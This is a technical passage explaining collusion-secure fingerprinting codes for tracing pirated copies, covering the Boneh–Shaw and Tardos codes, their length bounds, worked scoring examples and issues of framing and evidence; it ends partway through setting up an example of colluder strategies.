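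This is why the distributor picks a fingerprinting code at random from a large family and keeps the choice secret. The colluders may know the family, how the code is chosen and the tracing procedure. Each colluder also knows their own codeword, but not anyone else's.

Without this secrecy, even a modest error rate is out of reach. Faced with the majority word, the distributor might choose whom to accuse at random. The probabilities of accusing x, y and z add up to at most 1, so the two least likely to face accusation have a combined probability of at most 2/3. If those two are the colluders, the distributor fails at least a third of the time. Barg and colleagues extend the argument to coalitions of c users and get a minimum error of

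$$\frac{c-1}{2c-1},$$

which approaches one half as c grows.

They also show how much secrecy a distributor needs. If the distributor chooses secretly from K possible codes, at least one code is chosen with probability 1/K or more, and the colluders can guess that one. Against two colluders, the probability of error is therefore at least 1/(3K), so it never reaches zero. To get it down to one in a million, the distributor must choose from at least a third of a million codes, which takes a secret key of at least 19 bits.

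So the standard definition allows for some failure. A fingerprinting code is c-secure with error ε if, for every coalition of at most c users and every strategy they might use, the tracing procedure names a member of the coalition with probability at least

$$1 - \varepsilon.$$

The probability is taken over the distributor's secret choice and any random choices by the colluders. Accusing an innocent user and accusing nobody both count as failures, so the false accusation probability is at most ε.

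Fair coin flips already give such a code for two colluders. Suppose that the distributor chooses every bit of every codeword by a coin flip, keeps the codewords secret, and accuses the user whose codeword matches the pirate copy in the most positions. Let d be the number of positions where Alice and Bob differ. They both match the pirate copy in the other ℓ − d positions, and in each of the d positions exactly one of them matches, whatever they write. Their matches add up to

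$$2(\ell - d) + d = 2\ell - d.$$

One of them therefore has at least ℓ − d/2 matches. For ℓ = 100 that is about 75, while an innocent user has about 50, because the colluders know nothing about that user's bits. By a standard bound on such sums, the chance that a given innocent user does as well as the better-matching colluder is below $0.903^\ell$, which is less than 4 in 100,000 for ℓ = 100. With a million users and ℓ = 300, the chance that any innocent user does so is below one in ten million.

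If the distributor publishes the codewords, Alice and Bob can use the majority word again, and the error goes back up to at least a third. A third colluder also defeats the scheme, even if the codewords stay secret. The three colluders can write the less common of their symbols wherever they differ. All three hold the same symbol a quarter of the time, and otherwise each has a one in three chance of being the one who matches, so each colluder matches the pirate copy with probability

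$$\frac14 + \frac34 \times \frac13 = \frac12.$$

Innocent users match the pirated copy as often as the colluders do, so the distributor can no longer learn anything by counting matches. Boneh and Shaw designed their code to withstand larger coalitions.

Secrecy also makes framing harder, because colluders who don't know an innocent user's codeword can only produce it by luck. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg define a randomized frameproof code more strictly, requiring that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the coalition's envelope contain no outsider's codeword. They point out that a tracing code does not automatically satisfy this requirement.

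A c-secure code only has to identify one colluder, since the coalition may have used only one member's copy. Barg and colleagues constructed codes for coalitions of two with a stronger guarantee. Depending on the pirate copy, the distributor can either name both colluders, with a chance of error that falls exponentially as the code gets longer, or name one of them with certainty.

### Sequence keys on video discs

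AACS, the copy protection for HD-DVD and Blu-ray, includes a form of traitor tracing. Some segments of a film appear on the disc in several versions, each marked differently and encrypted separately. Each player has its own set of "sequence keys", which let it decrypt only certain versions. *Hybrid Traitor Tracing*, by Jin and Lotspiech, describes a typical arrangement with 256 versions of each film and a sequence of 255 films. Colluders can release one player's version of one film and another player's version of the next, but they cannot use a version for which they have no key, much as in the narrow-sense envelope. Jin and Lotspiech, who worked on the system at IBM, believed it was the first large-scale deployment of traitor tracing. Discs did not have to use sequence keys, however, and when Princeton CITP published *AACS*, a series of blog posts on the system, its researchers had not yet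 seen a disc that did.

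## The Boneh–Shaw code

A code made of fair coin flips stops working when a third user joins the coalition. Boneh and Shaw designed a code that works however many of its users collude. Its codewords follow a simple pattern that can be public. The distributor keeps secret only where each part of the pattern sits in the copy.

### Blocks in a secret order

For n users, the distributor starts with n − 1 blocks of d positions each. User i gets zeros in the first i − 1 blocks and ones in the rest, so the first user has only ones and the last has only zeros. The table shows the code for four users with d = 3.

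| User | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Codeword after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Alice | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111111111 |
| 2, Bob | 000 | 111 | 111 | 101110011 |
| 3, Carol | 000 | 000 | 111 | 001010010 |
| 4, Dave | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000000000 |

The distributor shuffles the nine positions the same way for everyone and keeps the order secret. Here, block 1 goes to positions 2, 6 and 7, block 2 to positions 1, 4 and 9, and block 3 to positions 3, 5 and 8.

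Only Bob has different symbols in blocks 1 and 2. Alice has ones in both, and Carol and Dave have zeros in both. Likewise, only Carol has different symbols in blocks 2 and 3. In general, blocks s − 1 and s differ only for user s, so a coalition without that user cannot tell their 2d positions apart. The colluders can choose how many ones to write there, but how those ones are split between the two blocks is random. If user s is innocent, the two blocks should therefore contain about the same number of ones. A clear imbalance points to user s, because only a coalition that includes user s can tell the blocks apart.

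The tests for the first and last users, Alice and Dave, are simpler. Only Alice has a 1 in block 1, so under the marking assumption a 1 there proves that she took part. A 0 in block 3 proves the same about Dave. A single misread bit can make either test convict an innocent user.

### Tracing a copy made by Bob and Dave

Suppose that Bob and Dave collude. Their codewords differ at positions 1, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 9. Three of these positions belong to block 2 and three to block 3, but Bob and Dave can't tell which without Carol's codeword. They choose the symbol at each of the six positions by a coin flip and produce the pirate word 100010011. The distributor undoes the shuffle and finds no ones in block 1, two in block 2 and two in block 3.

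Alice is not under suspicion, because block 1 has no ones. Position 3 belongs to block 3 and contains a 0, which only Dave could have supplied. Blocks 2 and 3 have equal numbers of ones, so there is no evidence against Carol. There is some evidence against Bob, because block 1 has no ones and block 2 has two, but three positions per block are too few to convict him. If he were innocent, the two ones would have fallen at random among the six positions of these blocks, and both would have landed in block 2 one time in five.

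With longer blocks, the distributor can set a proper threshold. Let $w_s$ be the number of ones in block s of the pirate copy, and let $k = w_{s-1} + w_s$. Boneh and Shaw accuse user s, for any s between the first and the last, if

$$w_{s-1} < \frac{k}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}}.$$

An innocent user should have about k/2 ones in each block. A standard bound puts the probability of such a large shortfall at no more than ε/(2n), so the chance of accusing any innocent user stays below ε. Boneh and Shaw proved that the tests always accuse somebody if

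$$d = 2n^2 \ln\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}.$$

For four users and ε = 1/1000, that is 288 positions per block, or 864 in total. If Bob and Dave flip coins again, they might produce a copy with 0, 150 and 139 ones in the three blocks:

| User | Ones found | Accused if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 in block 1 | block 1 has any ones | Cleared |
| Bob | 0 in block 1, 150 in block 2 | block 1 has fewer than 50 ones | Accused |
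| Carol | 150 in block 2, 139 in block 3 | block 2 has fewer than 109 ones | Cleared |
| Dave | 139 in block 3 | block 3 has any zeros | Accused |

### Why somebody always gets caught

To escape all the tests, colluders must leave the first block without any ones and put d ones in the last. The number of ones per block therefore has to rise from 0 to d. A steep rise between two neighbouring blocks incriminates the user who can tell them apart, so the colluders need to spread the rise over many small steps.

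Writing L for ln(2n/ε) and rearranging the test shows that user s escapes a rise only if

$$(w_s - w_{s-1})^2 \le 2L\,(w_s + w_{s-1}).$$

If the first block has no ones, this condition allows at most 2L ones in the second block, 6L in the third, 12L in the fourth, and s(s − 1)L in block s. The last block can therefore have at most (n − 1)(n − 2)L ones. If d is larger than that, the colluders cannot fill the last block with ones without triggering an accusation.

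The blocks must therefore grow with the square of the number of users. There are n − 1 of them, so the code length grows with the cube:

$$\ell = (n-1)\,d = 2n^2(n-1)\ln\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 1/1000, the code is 17,829 positions long for ten users and about 24 million for a hundred. For a million users, it would be about $4 \times 10^{19}$ positions long, which is more than any film or AI model could hold.

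### A second layer for many users

Much of that length protects against coalitions that will never form, since a million users are not all going to collude. To serve many users against at most c colluders, Boneh and Shaw combined the block code with a random code over a small alphabet. The construction has two layers:

1. For the outer code, the distributor divides the film into m segments and gives each user a random string of m symbols, one per segment, from an alphabet of 2c symbols.
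2. For the inner code, the distributor writes each symbol into its segment as a codeword of a block code with 2c codewords. Every segment has its own secret shuffle.

The inner code can identify a symbol that at least one colluder had in a given segment. It cannot identify a person, because many users share that symbol. It performs well because the colluders have at most c of the 2c symbols in the segment, and the block code works against any number of colluders.

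The distributor runs the block code's tests on every segment, obtains a string of m symbols, and accuses the user whose string matches it in the most segments. If all the tests are right, every symbol came from a colluder, so at least one of the c colluders matches in m/c or more segments. An innocent user matches in about m/(2c) segments. Chor, Fiat and Naor compared a subscriber's keys with those in a pirate decoder in the same way.

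The number of segments has to grow roughly as c log(n/ε) so that no innocent user gets twice the expected number of matches by luck. The length of each segment grows roughly as c³. The code length therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of users, as c⁴ log n times a further logarithm that depends mainly on the error probability.

Suppose a film service has a million subscribers, wants to withstand ten colluders, and accepts ε = 1/1000. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, 1,040 segments are enough. At least one colluder matches the pirated copy in 104 or more segments, while an innocent subscriber matches it in 52 on average. The chance that any innocent subscriber reaches 104 is below one in 2,000.

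The other half of the permitted error goes to the inner code, which must decode all 1,040 segments correctly. This requires 19 blocks of 14,590 positions in each segment, so the full codeword has about 288 million positions. A two-hour film at 24 frames a second would have to carry about 1,670 marks in every frame.

That is far less than the block code alone would need, but still too much for most films, because a mark that survives compression usually takes up a good deal of the picture. Protecting against 100 colluders instead of ten would make the code more than 10,000 times longer, and Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, thought that file-sharing networks could produce coalitions of 100 or more.

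### How much of the length better proofs can save

Some of these 288 million positions are unnecessary because the proof uses loose bounds. For example, the largest rise the tests can miss is (n − 1)(n − 2)L, but Boneh and Shaw's formula sets the block length d at 2n²L. In the four-user example, 54 positions per block are enough instead of 288. In the two-layer code for a million subscribers, where each block code has 20 codewords, the same correction reduces the length to about 123 million.

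The inner code also doesn't need to get every segment right. A wrong symbol in one segment removes at most one of a colluder's matches, and it is no more likely than any other symbol to match a given innocent user. If the distributor lets the inner code fail in one segment in a hundred and uses 1,200 segments to make up for the lost matches, blocks of 2,837 positions suffice. The total falls to about 65 million positions, with the same error guarantee and the same basic construction.

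The ordinary procedure passes only one symbol per segment from the inner code to the outer code. In the four-user example, the tests implicated both Bob and Dave, so passing on only one of them would discard the evidence against the other. Schaathun and Fernandez (2005), in *Boneh-Shaw Fingerprinting and Soft Decision Decoding*, instead used soft output, which passes on how strongly the evidence supports each symbol, so that a near-certain segment can count for more than a doubtful one. They showed that this allows significantly shorter codewords.

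The block code can also be shorter if only c of its n users collude. Fernandez and Cotrina (2006), in *Obtaining Asymptotic Fingerprint Codes Through a New Analysis of the Boneh-Shaw Codes*, found that a length of the order of

$$n\,c^2 \log\frac{n}{\varepsilon}$$

is then enough, instead of n³ log(n/ε). The reason is that the number of ones can rise sharply only at blocks that a colluder can tell apart. With c colluders there are at most c such places, however many blocks lie between them, and a rise from 0 to d in so few steps is harder to hide. For a hundred users and five colluders, n³ is 400 times as large as nc². The saving is smaller within the two-layer code, where each segment has only twice as many codewords as there may be colluders. It changes the constant there but leaves the c⁴ in place.

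### What no proof can save

Peikert and colleagues asked how short such a code could be. They took any c + 1 users and considered the c + 1 coalitions that each leave out one of them. If all these coalitions have a reasonable chance of producing the same pirate words, the distributor can't safely accuse anybody, because every user is missing from one of the coalitions. This is similar to the majority word argument for three users, except that here the colluders succeed only with some probability.

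Their attack is simple. At each position, the colluders count how many of them have a 1, then write a 1 with a probability that depends on the count:

| Colluders out of ten with a 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of writing a 1 | 0% | 2% | 8% | 18% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 98% | 100% |

The first and last entries keep the colluders within the marking assumption. The probability grows with the square of the count up to one half, and above one half it mirrors the lower values.

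Swapping one colluder for the user they left out changes the count by at most one. To learn who took part, the distributor has to distinguish neighbouring probabilities in the table, such as 2 percent and 8 percent. Distinguishing a small probability p from p + δ takes on the order of p/δ² positions. When p grows with the square of the count, this ratio is roughly c²/8 at every step, so no step is much easier for the distributor to detect than the others. The probabilities that barely escape Boneh and Shaw's tests also rise roughly quadratically.

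For the block code with c + 1 users, it follows that d must be at least of the order of c² log(1/(cε)). There are c blocks, so the code cannot be shorter than the order of

$$c^3 \log\frac{1}{c\varepsilon}.$$

Boneh and Shaw's block code already has a length of this order. A better proof can reduce the constant, as it does for the four users, but the length must remain cubic when nearly all the users may collude.

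Peikert and colleagues then extended the argument to a whole family of codes. A column is the list of symbols that the users have at one position. In these codes the distributor takes a public list of columns, repeats each one d times and hides only the order. Since the list is public, colluders can often work out the missing user's symbol at a position from their own symbols there. They have to guess only where two columns on the list differ in nothing but that user's symbol. The resulting bound, which assumes that such pairs are spread fairly evenly over the users, is of the order of

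$$\frac{c^3}{\log c}\,\log\frac{1}{c\varepsilon}.$$

A better choice of columns could therefore shorten the block code by at most a factor of log c. The researchers proposed a list of columns that might achieve this reduction, but had no tracing procedure for it.

The lower bound on length for any code was only c² log(1/(cε)). Boneh and Shaw's own lower bound was proportional to c, so the new bound narrowed the gap but still allowed codes much shorter than theirs. Comparing c³/log c with c² suggests that most of the block code's extra factor of c comes from repeating a public list of columns.

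These bounds hold only for very small error probabilities, and Peikert and colleagues did not know whether they extend to practical ones. The general bound requires ln(1/ε) to be at least a constant times k log c, where k is the expected number of different columns. Eleven users can have up to $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ different columns. If a code used all of them, with c = 10 and a constant of 1 (the proof does not specify the constant), the bound would apply only to error probabilities below $10^{-2048}$. The block code for eleven users has only ten different columns, so the condition is much easier to meet, but it still requires smaller error probabilities than most distributors would need.

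Peikert and colleagues suggested several ways around the c³/log c limit, such as building codes directly for more than c + 1 users or repeating some columns more often than others. They also suggested choosing the columns at random and keeping them secret, which is how the Tardos code reaches a length that grows with c².

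## The Tardos code

In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) replaced Boneh and Shaw's public list of columns with random, secret columns. The length of his code grows as c² log(n/ε), roughly the square root of theirs. For the film service with a million subscribers and ten colluders, his original formula gives about 207,000 positions, while the two-layer code needs 65 million even with tighter proofs. Later versions of his code are much shorter.

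### Coins with secret biases

The distributor first chooses a secret number $p_i$ between 0 and 1 for each position i. This is the position's bias, the probability that a user gets a 1 there. The distributor then flips a separate coin with that bias for each user.

To choose a bias, the distributor picks an angle r at random between 0 and 90 degrees and sets $p_i = \sin^2 r$. The biases then follow the arcsine distribution, whose density is

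$$f(p) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This density is lowest at one half and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. About 41 percent of the biases are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 percent if all values were equally likely. The distributor also excludes biases closer to 0 or 1 than a small number δ. Tardos used δ = 1/(300c).

Extreme biases matter because they make it likely that all the colluders hold the same symbol. Where the bias is 0.02, ten colluders will probably all hold a 0, and under the marking assumption they have to reproduce it. The table gives the share of positions at which every member of a coalition holds the same symbol (ignoring the cut-off).

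| Colluders | Fair coins | Arcsine biases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 11% |

With Tardos's biases, ten colluders have no choice of symbol at about a third of the positions, and a hundred colluders have no choice at about a ninth.

### Scoring a user

A match between a user and the pirate copy means little if nearly everybody holds that symbol, and a great deal if hardly anybody does. Tardos therefore weighted each match by the rarity of the symbol. The version of the score in common use today comes from Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*. If $x_i^{(j)}$ is user j's bit in position i and $y_i$ is the bit in the pirate copy, the user's score there is

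$$S_i^{(j)} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x_i^{(j)} - p_i}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}} & \text{if } y_i = 1, \\[2ex] -\dfrac{x_i^{(j)} - p_i}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}} & \text{if } y_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

The fraction is the number of standard deviations by which the user's bit differs from the average bit at that position. Some values show how much rarity counts:

| Bias | Match on a 1 | Match on a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | +0.10 |
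| 0.1 | +3 | +0.33 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | +3 |

A user whose symbol differs from the one in the pirate copy loses as many points as they would have gained if the pirate copy had contained their symbol. The distributor adds up each user's scores over all positions and accuses everyone whose total exceeds a threshold Z. This may be one person, several or nobody.

Suppose Alice and Bob collude again, Carol is innocent, and the code has six positions. Alice and Bob differ at positions 1, 3 and 5, and they write a 1 at all three.

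| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bias | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Carol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Pirate copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Alice's score | +3 | +0.33 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.33 | **+3.5** |
| Bob's score | −0.33 | +0.33 | +1 | +0.5 | −3 | +0.33 | **−1.17** |
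| Carol's score | −0.33 | +0.33 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.33 | **+2.17** |

Alice and Carol each match the pirate copy in five positions out of six, so counting matches would not distinguish them. Alice scores higher because she has the 1 in position 1, which only one user in ten has. Although Bob is guilty, he looks the least suspicious of the three.

If the pair had written a 0 in position 1, Alice's total would have fallen to −2.5. But they know only that one of them has a 1 there and the other has a 0. That is equally likely under a bias of 0.1 or 0.9, and under a bias of 0.9, writing a 0 would have added three points to Bob's score. Six positions are far too few for an accusation, since an innocent user can score a few points by luck.

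### How long the code has to be

The length follows from comparing how far luck can carry an innocent user with how many points a coalition cannot avoid.

Colluders know nothing about an innocent user's coin flips, so the pirate copy is independent of them. At a position with bias p, the innocent user has a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p. The average score is therefore

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} - (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 0,$$

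and the variance is

$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{p} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.$$

Over ℓ positions the total has mean 0 and variance ℓ. With many positions it follows a normal curve fairly closely, so it exceeds Z with a probability of at most about $e^{-Z^2/(2\ell)}$. The distributor wants this to be ε/n for each user, so that the chance of accusing any of the n users wrongly stays below ε. This gives a threshold of

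$$Z = \sqrt{2\ell\ln(n/\varepsilon)}.$$

For the coalition, suppose that x of its c members have a 1 at some position. If they write a 1, their scores there add up to $(x - cp)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and if they write a 0, to minus that. Given the bias, a particular set of x members holds the ones with probability $p^x(1-p)^{c-x}$. Multiplying this probability by the sum of the scores and by the arcsine density, and simplifying, leaves

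$$\frac{1}{\pi}\,\frac{d}{dp}\Big[p^x(1-p)^{c-x}\Big].$$

To average over the secret bias, one integrates this from 0 to 1, which gives the difference between the values of the bracket at the two ends, divided by π. If the colluders disagree, x is neither 0 nor c, the bracket is zero at both ends, and the average is zero. Whatever they write at a detectable position, they neither gain nor lose points on average. If they all have a 1, they must write it, and the average is 1/π. If they all have a 0, it is again 1/π. So the coalition's total averages

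$$\frac{2\ell}{\pi}$$

whatever its strategy and however many members it has. All of it comes from the positions where the colluders agree. (The cut-off leaves small remainders at the two ends of the integral, so a real coalition's choices do have a slight effect.)

If the coalition's total is more than cZ, at least one member must be above Z. Setting 2ℓ/π equal to cZ and solving for ℓ gives

$$\ell = \frac{\pi^2}{2}\,c^2\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}, \qquad Z = \pi c\ln\frac{n}{\varepsilon}.$$

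The required length grows with the square of c because, at a given length, c colluders split a total score that does not depend on c, while the random variation in an innocent user's score grows only with the square root of the length. Doubling the number of colluders halves each one's average score, so the code must be four times as long to distinguish them from innocent users equally well.

With a thousand users, ε = 0.001 and c = 10, the formula gives 6,818 positions and a threshold of 434 points. An innocent user's score has a standard deviation of about 83 points, so the threshold is more than five standard deviations above that user's expected score. The colluders also average 434 points each, so sometimes they will all stay below the threshold. A distributor who wants to catch one nearly every time needs a somewhat longer code.

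### How the constant fell from 100 to 5

Tardos's original code had a length of 100c² ln(n/ε) and a threshold of 20c ln(n/ε), with the logarithm rounded up. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues noted that the constants 100 and 20 looked arbitrary. They and others looked for bounds in the proof that could be tightened.

Some of the slack made it needlessly unlikely that every colluder would escape. Tardos's proof keeps the chance of this below $(\varepsilon/n)^{c/4}$. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and ten colluders, that is one in $10^{15}$, although the chance of accusing an innocent user may be as high as one in a thousand. Most distributors would rather have a higher chance of missing the colluders than of accusing an innocent user. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, give the example of a distributor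 who lets the whole coalition escape three times out of four. If its members keep publishing copies, the distributor will still catch one after four copies on average. Škorić and colleagues found that the constant could fall only to about 90 if the two errors stayed linked as in Tardos's proof. By setting the errors separately, they reduced it to about 45 in realistic cases and to 4π², or about 39.5, for large coalitions.

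More slack came from the bound on an innocent user's luck. For any positive number α, the chance that a total S exceeds Z is at most the average of $e^{\alpha S}$ divided by $e^{\alpha Z}$. To estimate that average, Tardos used the inequality

$$e^x \le 1 + x + x^2,$$

which holds for x below 1.7. With the best choice of α, this bounds the chance at $e^{-Z^2/(4\ell)}$, whereas the normal curve gives $e^{-Z^2/(2\ell)}$. Blayer and Tassa replaced x² by rx² for an adjustable r. The inequality can then hold for any r above 1/2, as long as x is small enough, and as r approaches 1/2 the bound approaches the one from the normal curve. That halves the length. It also shows why the distributor has to cut off extreme biases, since a match at a bias of one in a million would be worth a thousand points, and the inequality would fail.

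The largest reduction in code length came from changing the score. Tardos counted only the positions where the pirate copy has a 1. Positions where every colluder holds a 0 therefore add nothing to the coalition's total, which averages only ℓ/π. The symmetric score of Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik also counts the zeros. This doubles the coalition's average without changing the bound on the variance of an innocent user's score, so the code can be a quarter as long.

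Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, combined the symmetric score with Blayer and Tassa's proof. They proved that a constant of 23.79 is enough for coalitions of two or more, and that the constant approaches π²/2, about 4.93, for large coalitions. The table gives the resulting lengths for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001.

| Version | Constant | Proved for | c = 2 | c = 10 |
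|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos | 100 | all coalition sizes | 5,526 | 138,155 |
| Blayer and Tassa | 85 | all coalition sizes | 4,697 | 117,432 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 23.79 | all coalition sizes | 1,315 | 32,867 |
| Laarhoven and de Weger | 4.93 | very large coalitions | 273 | 6,818 |

The last row understates what the arcsine biases need against small coalitions. Its formula leaves out a correction that shrinks only with the cube root of c, so making the coalition a thousand times larger makes the correction only ten times smaller. With few positions, rare symbols also make the normal curve a poor approximation of an innocent user's score. For c = 2 the threshold would be about 87 points, and a single match on a symbol that one user in a thousand holds is worth 32. *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* (Simone and Škorić, 2011) studies how accurate the normal approximation is,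 which matters most for the tiny probabilities that a distributor needs.

The true requirement is probably below the third row, because the proofs still use loose bounds. In simulations of the code with the original score, Blayer and Tassa could usually use a constant below 8, even when the colluders used their best strategy. This result applies only to the sizes and error rates they simulated, and a modest number of trials is too few to confirm an error rate of one in a billion. Škorić and Oosterwijk (2012), in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited*, shortened the proof with different inequalities and slightly tightened the bound on the probability of missing every colluder.

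Even the shortest of these lengths can be too long for a film. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video fingerprinting system at about seven bits per minute, or 840 bits in two hours. With a million subscribers and ε = 0.001, the large-coalition formula gives 10,226 positions for ten colluders, which would need about 24 hours of video. A two-hour film can hold a code that resists at most two colluders. The distributor can add up scores over several films if the same people keep colluding, or use more than two versions of each mark. Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik calculated that three versions would shorten the code by 35 percent and ten versions by 80 percent, if colluders can insert only versions they hold.

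### A short list of biases

A computer cannot exactly store a bias drawn from a continuous range, and Tardos's proof did not cover rounding. Storing the biases accurately also takes memory. In *Optimization of Memory Usage in Tardos's Fingerprinting Codes*, Nuida, Hagiwara and colleagues showed that the distributor can choose the biases from a short list instead.

They looked for lists that keep the most useful property of the arcsine distribution, namely that colluders who disagree at a position gain nothing on average by writing one symbol rather than the other. The shortest such list has c/2 biases, rounded up. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013), in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited*, give the formula, which uses the roots of Legendre polynomials, a standard family in numerical integration. It produces these lists:

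| Colluders | Biases | How often the distributor uses each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | always |
| 4 | 0.211, 0.789 | half the time |
| 10 | 0.047, 0.231, 0.5, 0.769, 0.953 | about a fifth of the time |

For two colluders, the best list contains only a fair coin. The bound given earlier for fair coins, $0.903^\ell$ per innocent user, shows that 136 positions are enough for a thousand users and ε = 0.001 if the distributor accuses the user with the most matches. That is about half the 273 positions given by the large-coalition formula.

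For four colluders among 400 users and an error probability of at most $10^{-11}$, Nuida and colleagues proved that 19,750 positions suffice, where Tardos's formula gives 51,200. Recording which of the two biases applies takes one bit per position instead of 32. Together with the shorter code, this shrinks the list of biases from 1.6 million bits to under 20,000. They also worked out how much rounding the scores changes the error probabilities.

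As c grows, the lists get longer and approach the arcsine distribution, as Laarhoven and de Weger proved in 2013. It follows that π²/2 is the best possible constant for the symmetric score with large coalitions, about two and a half times the theoretical minimum for any code.

A short list of biases is a disadvantage if the distributor underestimates the size of the coalition. A fair-coin code, for example, fails completely against three colluders. The continuous distribution of biases changes little with c, and Laarhoven and de Weger expect a code that uses it to keep a good chance of catching a coalition slightly larger than planned.

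### Adding users and keeping secrets

The distributor can add users at any time by generating their codewords from the existing biases and fresh coin flips, without changing anyone else's copy. In Boneh and Shaw's block code, by contrast, the number of users fixes the number of blocks. The only limit in Tardos's code is the threshold, which depends on n. If the number of users grows tenfold and the distributor leaves the threshold unchanged, the chance of accusing some innocent user also grows about tenfold. The distributor can easily plan for growth, because a code for a million users is only 50 percent longer than a code for a thousand.

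The biases must stay secret, like the users' codewords. Colluders can guess at a bias from their own bits (if nine out of ten have a 0, it is probably low). The calculation of the coalition's average allows for such guesses, but not for colluders who know the biases. They could write whichever symbol gives them the lower combined score at each detectable position. For two colluders, this would halve the average total from 2ℓ/π to ℓ/π. Four or more could push it below zero and look less suspicious than innocent users.

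Carol has strong protection as long as her codeword stays secret. Colluders who know it can raise her score by copying her rare symbols wherever their own copies differ. The calculation for innocent users doesn't depend on the coalition's size, so Tardos's bound on false accusations holds even if more than c users collude. Twenty colluders facing a code built for ten would average 217 points each, half the threshold, and would probably escape, but Carol would be no more likely to be accused. The calculation doesn't use the marking assumption either. If compression damages marks at random, the colluders lose points and Carol's average stays at zero. A single misread bit could decide one of Boneh and Shaw's tests, but here it affects only one of the thousands of positions that contribute to each user's score.

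### What an accusation proves

An accusation is statistical evidence that the pirate copy contains material from the accused user's copy. With ε = 0.001, the chance that the distributor accuses an innocent user is at most one in a thousand for each traced copy. If the distributor traces a hundred pirate copies, each with its own independent code, the chance of at least one false accusation could be almost 10 percent.

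The probability that an accused person is innocent also differs from ε, because it depends on how often the procedure catches guilty users. If it catches a colluder in half of all cases, at most about one in 500 cases with an accusation will involve an innocent person. If most coalitions are so large that it catches a colluder only once in a thousand cases, up to half of the cases with an accusation could involve an innocent person. A score far above the threshold is much stronger evidence of guilt than one just above it, because the probability that an innocent user reaches a score by luck falls quickly as the score rises.

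The evidence also concerns copies, not people. Laarhoven and de Weger count a person who holds several copies as several users. An accused user's score would be the same if somebody had stolen their copy or broken into their computer.

A dishonest distributor is harder to rule out. The distributor knows every codeword and can produce Carol's copy, leak it, and accuse her. An employee with access to the same files could do the same. Carol's score would be as high as if she had leaked the copy herself, so a court could not use the marks to tell the two cases apart.

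Tardos's code also allows a subtler kind of fraud, because the score depends on biases that only the distributor knows. Suppose Carol matches a pirate copy in half of its 6,818 positions, as anyone might by flipping fair coins. The distributor could claim that her symbol was rare (one user in ten) wherever she matched and common (nine users in ten) wherever she didn't. Each match would then add 3 points and each mismatch would subtract a third of a point, for a total of about 9,100 against a threshold of 434. To prevent this, the distributor can deposit a sealed list of the biases with a third party before selling any copies. But opening the list in court makes the biases public, and later coalitions could use them to lower their scores on any copies that carry the same code.

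Asymmetric fingerprinting tries to prevent framing by giving the buyer a copy that the seller does not fully know. If that exact copy leaks, the seller can't have made it. One tool is oblivious transfer, in which the seller offers several items and the buyer receives one without the seller learning which. For a position with bias 0.1, the seller could offer ten encrypted versions of a scene in random order, one marked with a 1 and nine with a 0, and the buyer could pick one blindly.

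With this simple method, the seller would have to send ten scenes for every one that the buyer can watch. *Communication Optimal Tardos-Based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* presents a scheme in which the seller transmits little more than the file itself, provided the file is sufficiently large. The scheme uses an oblivious transfer built from homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. It had been an open question whether such a scheme could be efficient.

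## The colluders' best strategies and the shortest possible codes

With the symmetric score, a Tardos code must be about (π²/2)c² ln(n/ε) positions long to work against a large coalition. Whether a shorter code would be enough depends partly on how the colluders combine their copies, because some methods reveal more about them than others. Researchers therefore treat tracing as a game in which the distributor chooses the biases and the colluders choose what to write where their copies differ. Together, these choices determine how long the code must be.

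### Five strategies

If the colluders treat all positions and all members alike, their strategy is a list of probabilities $\theta_z$, where $\theta_z$ is the chance that they write a 1 when z of the c members have a 1. The marking assumption fixes $\theta_0 = 0$ and $\theta_c = 1$, and the colluders can choose the rest freely.

Alice, Bob and Dave collude this time, with the following codewords:

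| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bias | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Alice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

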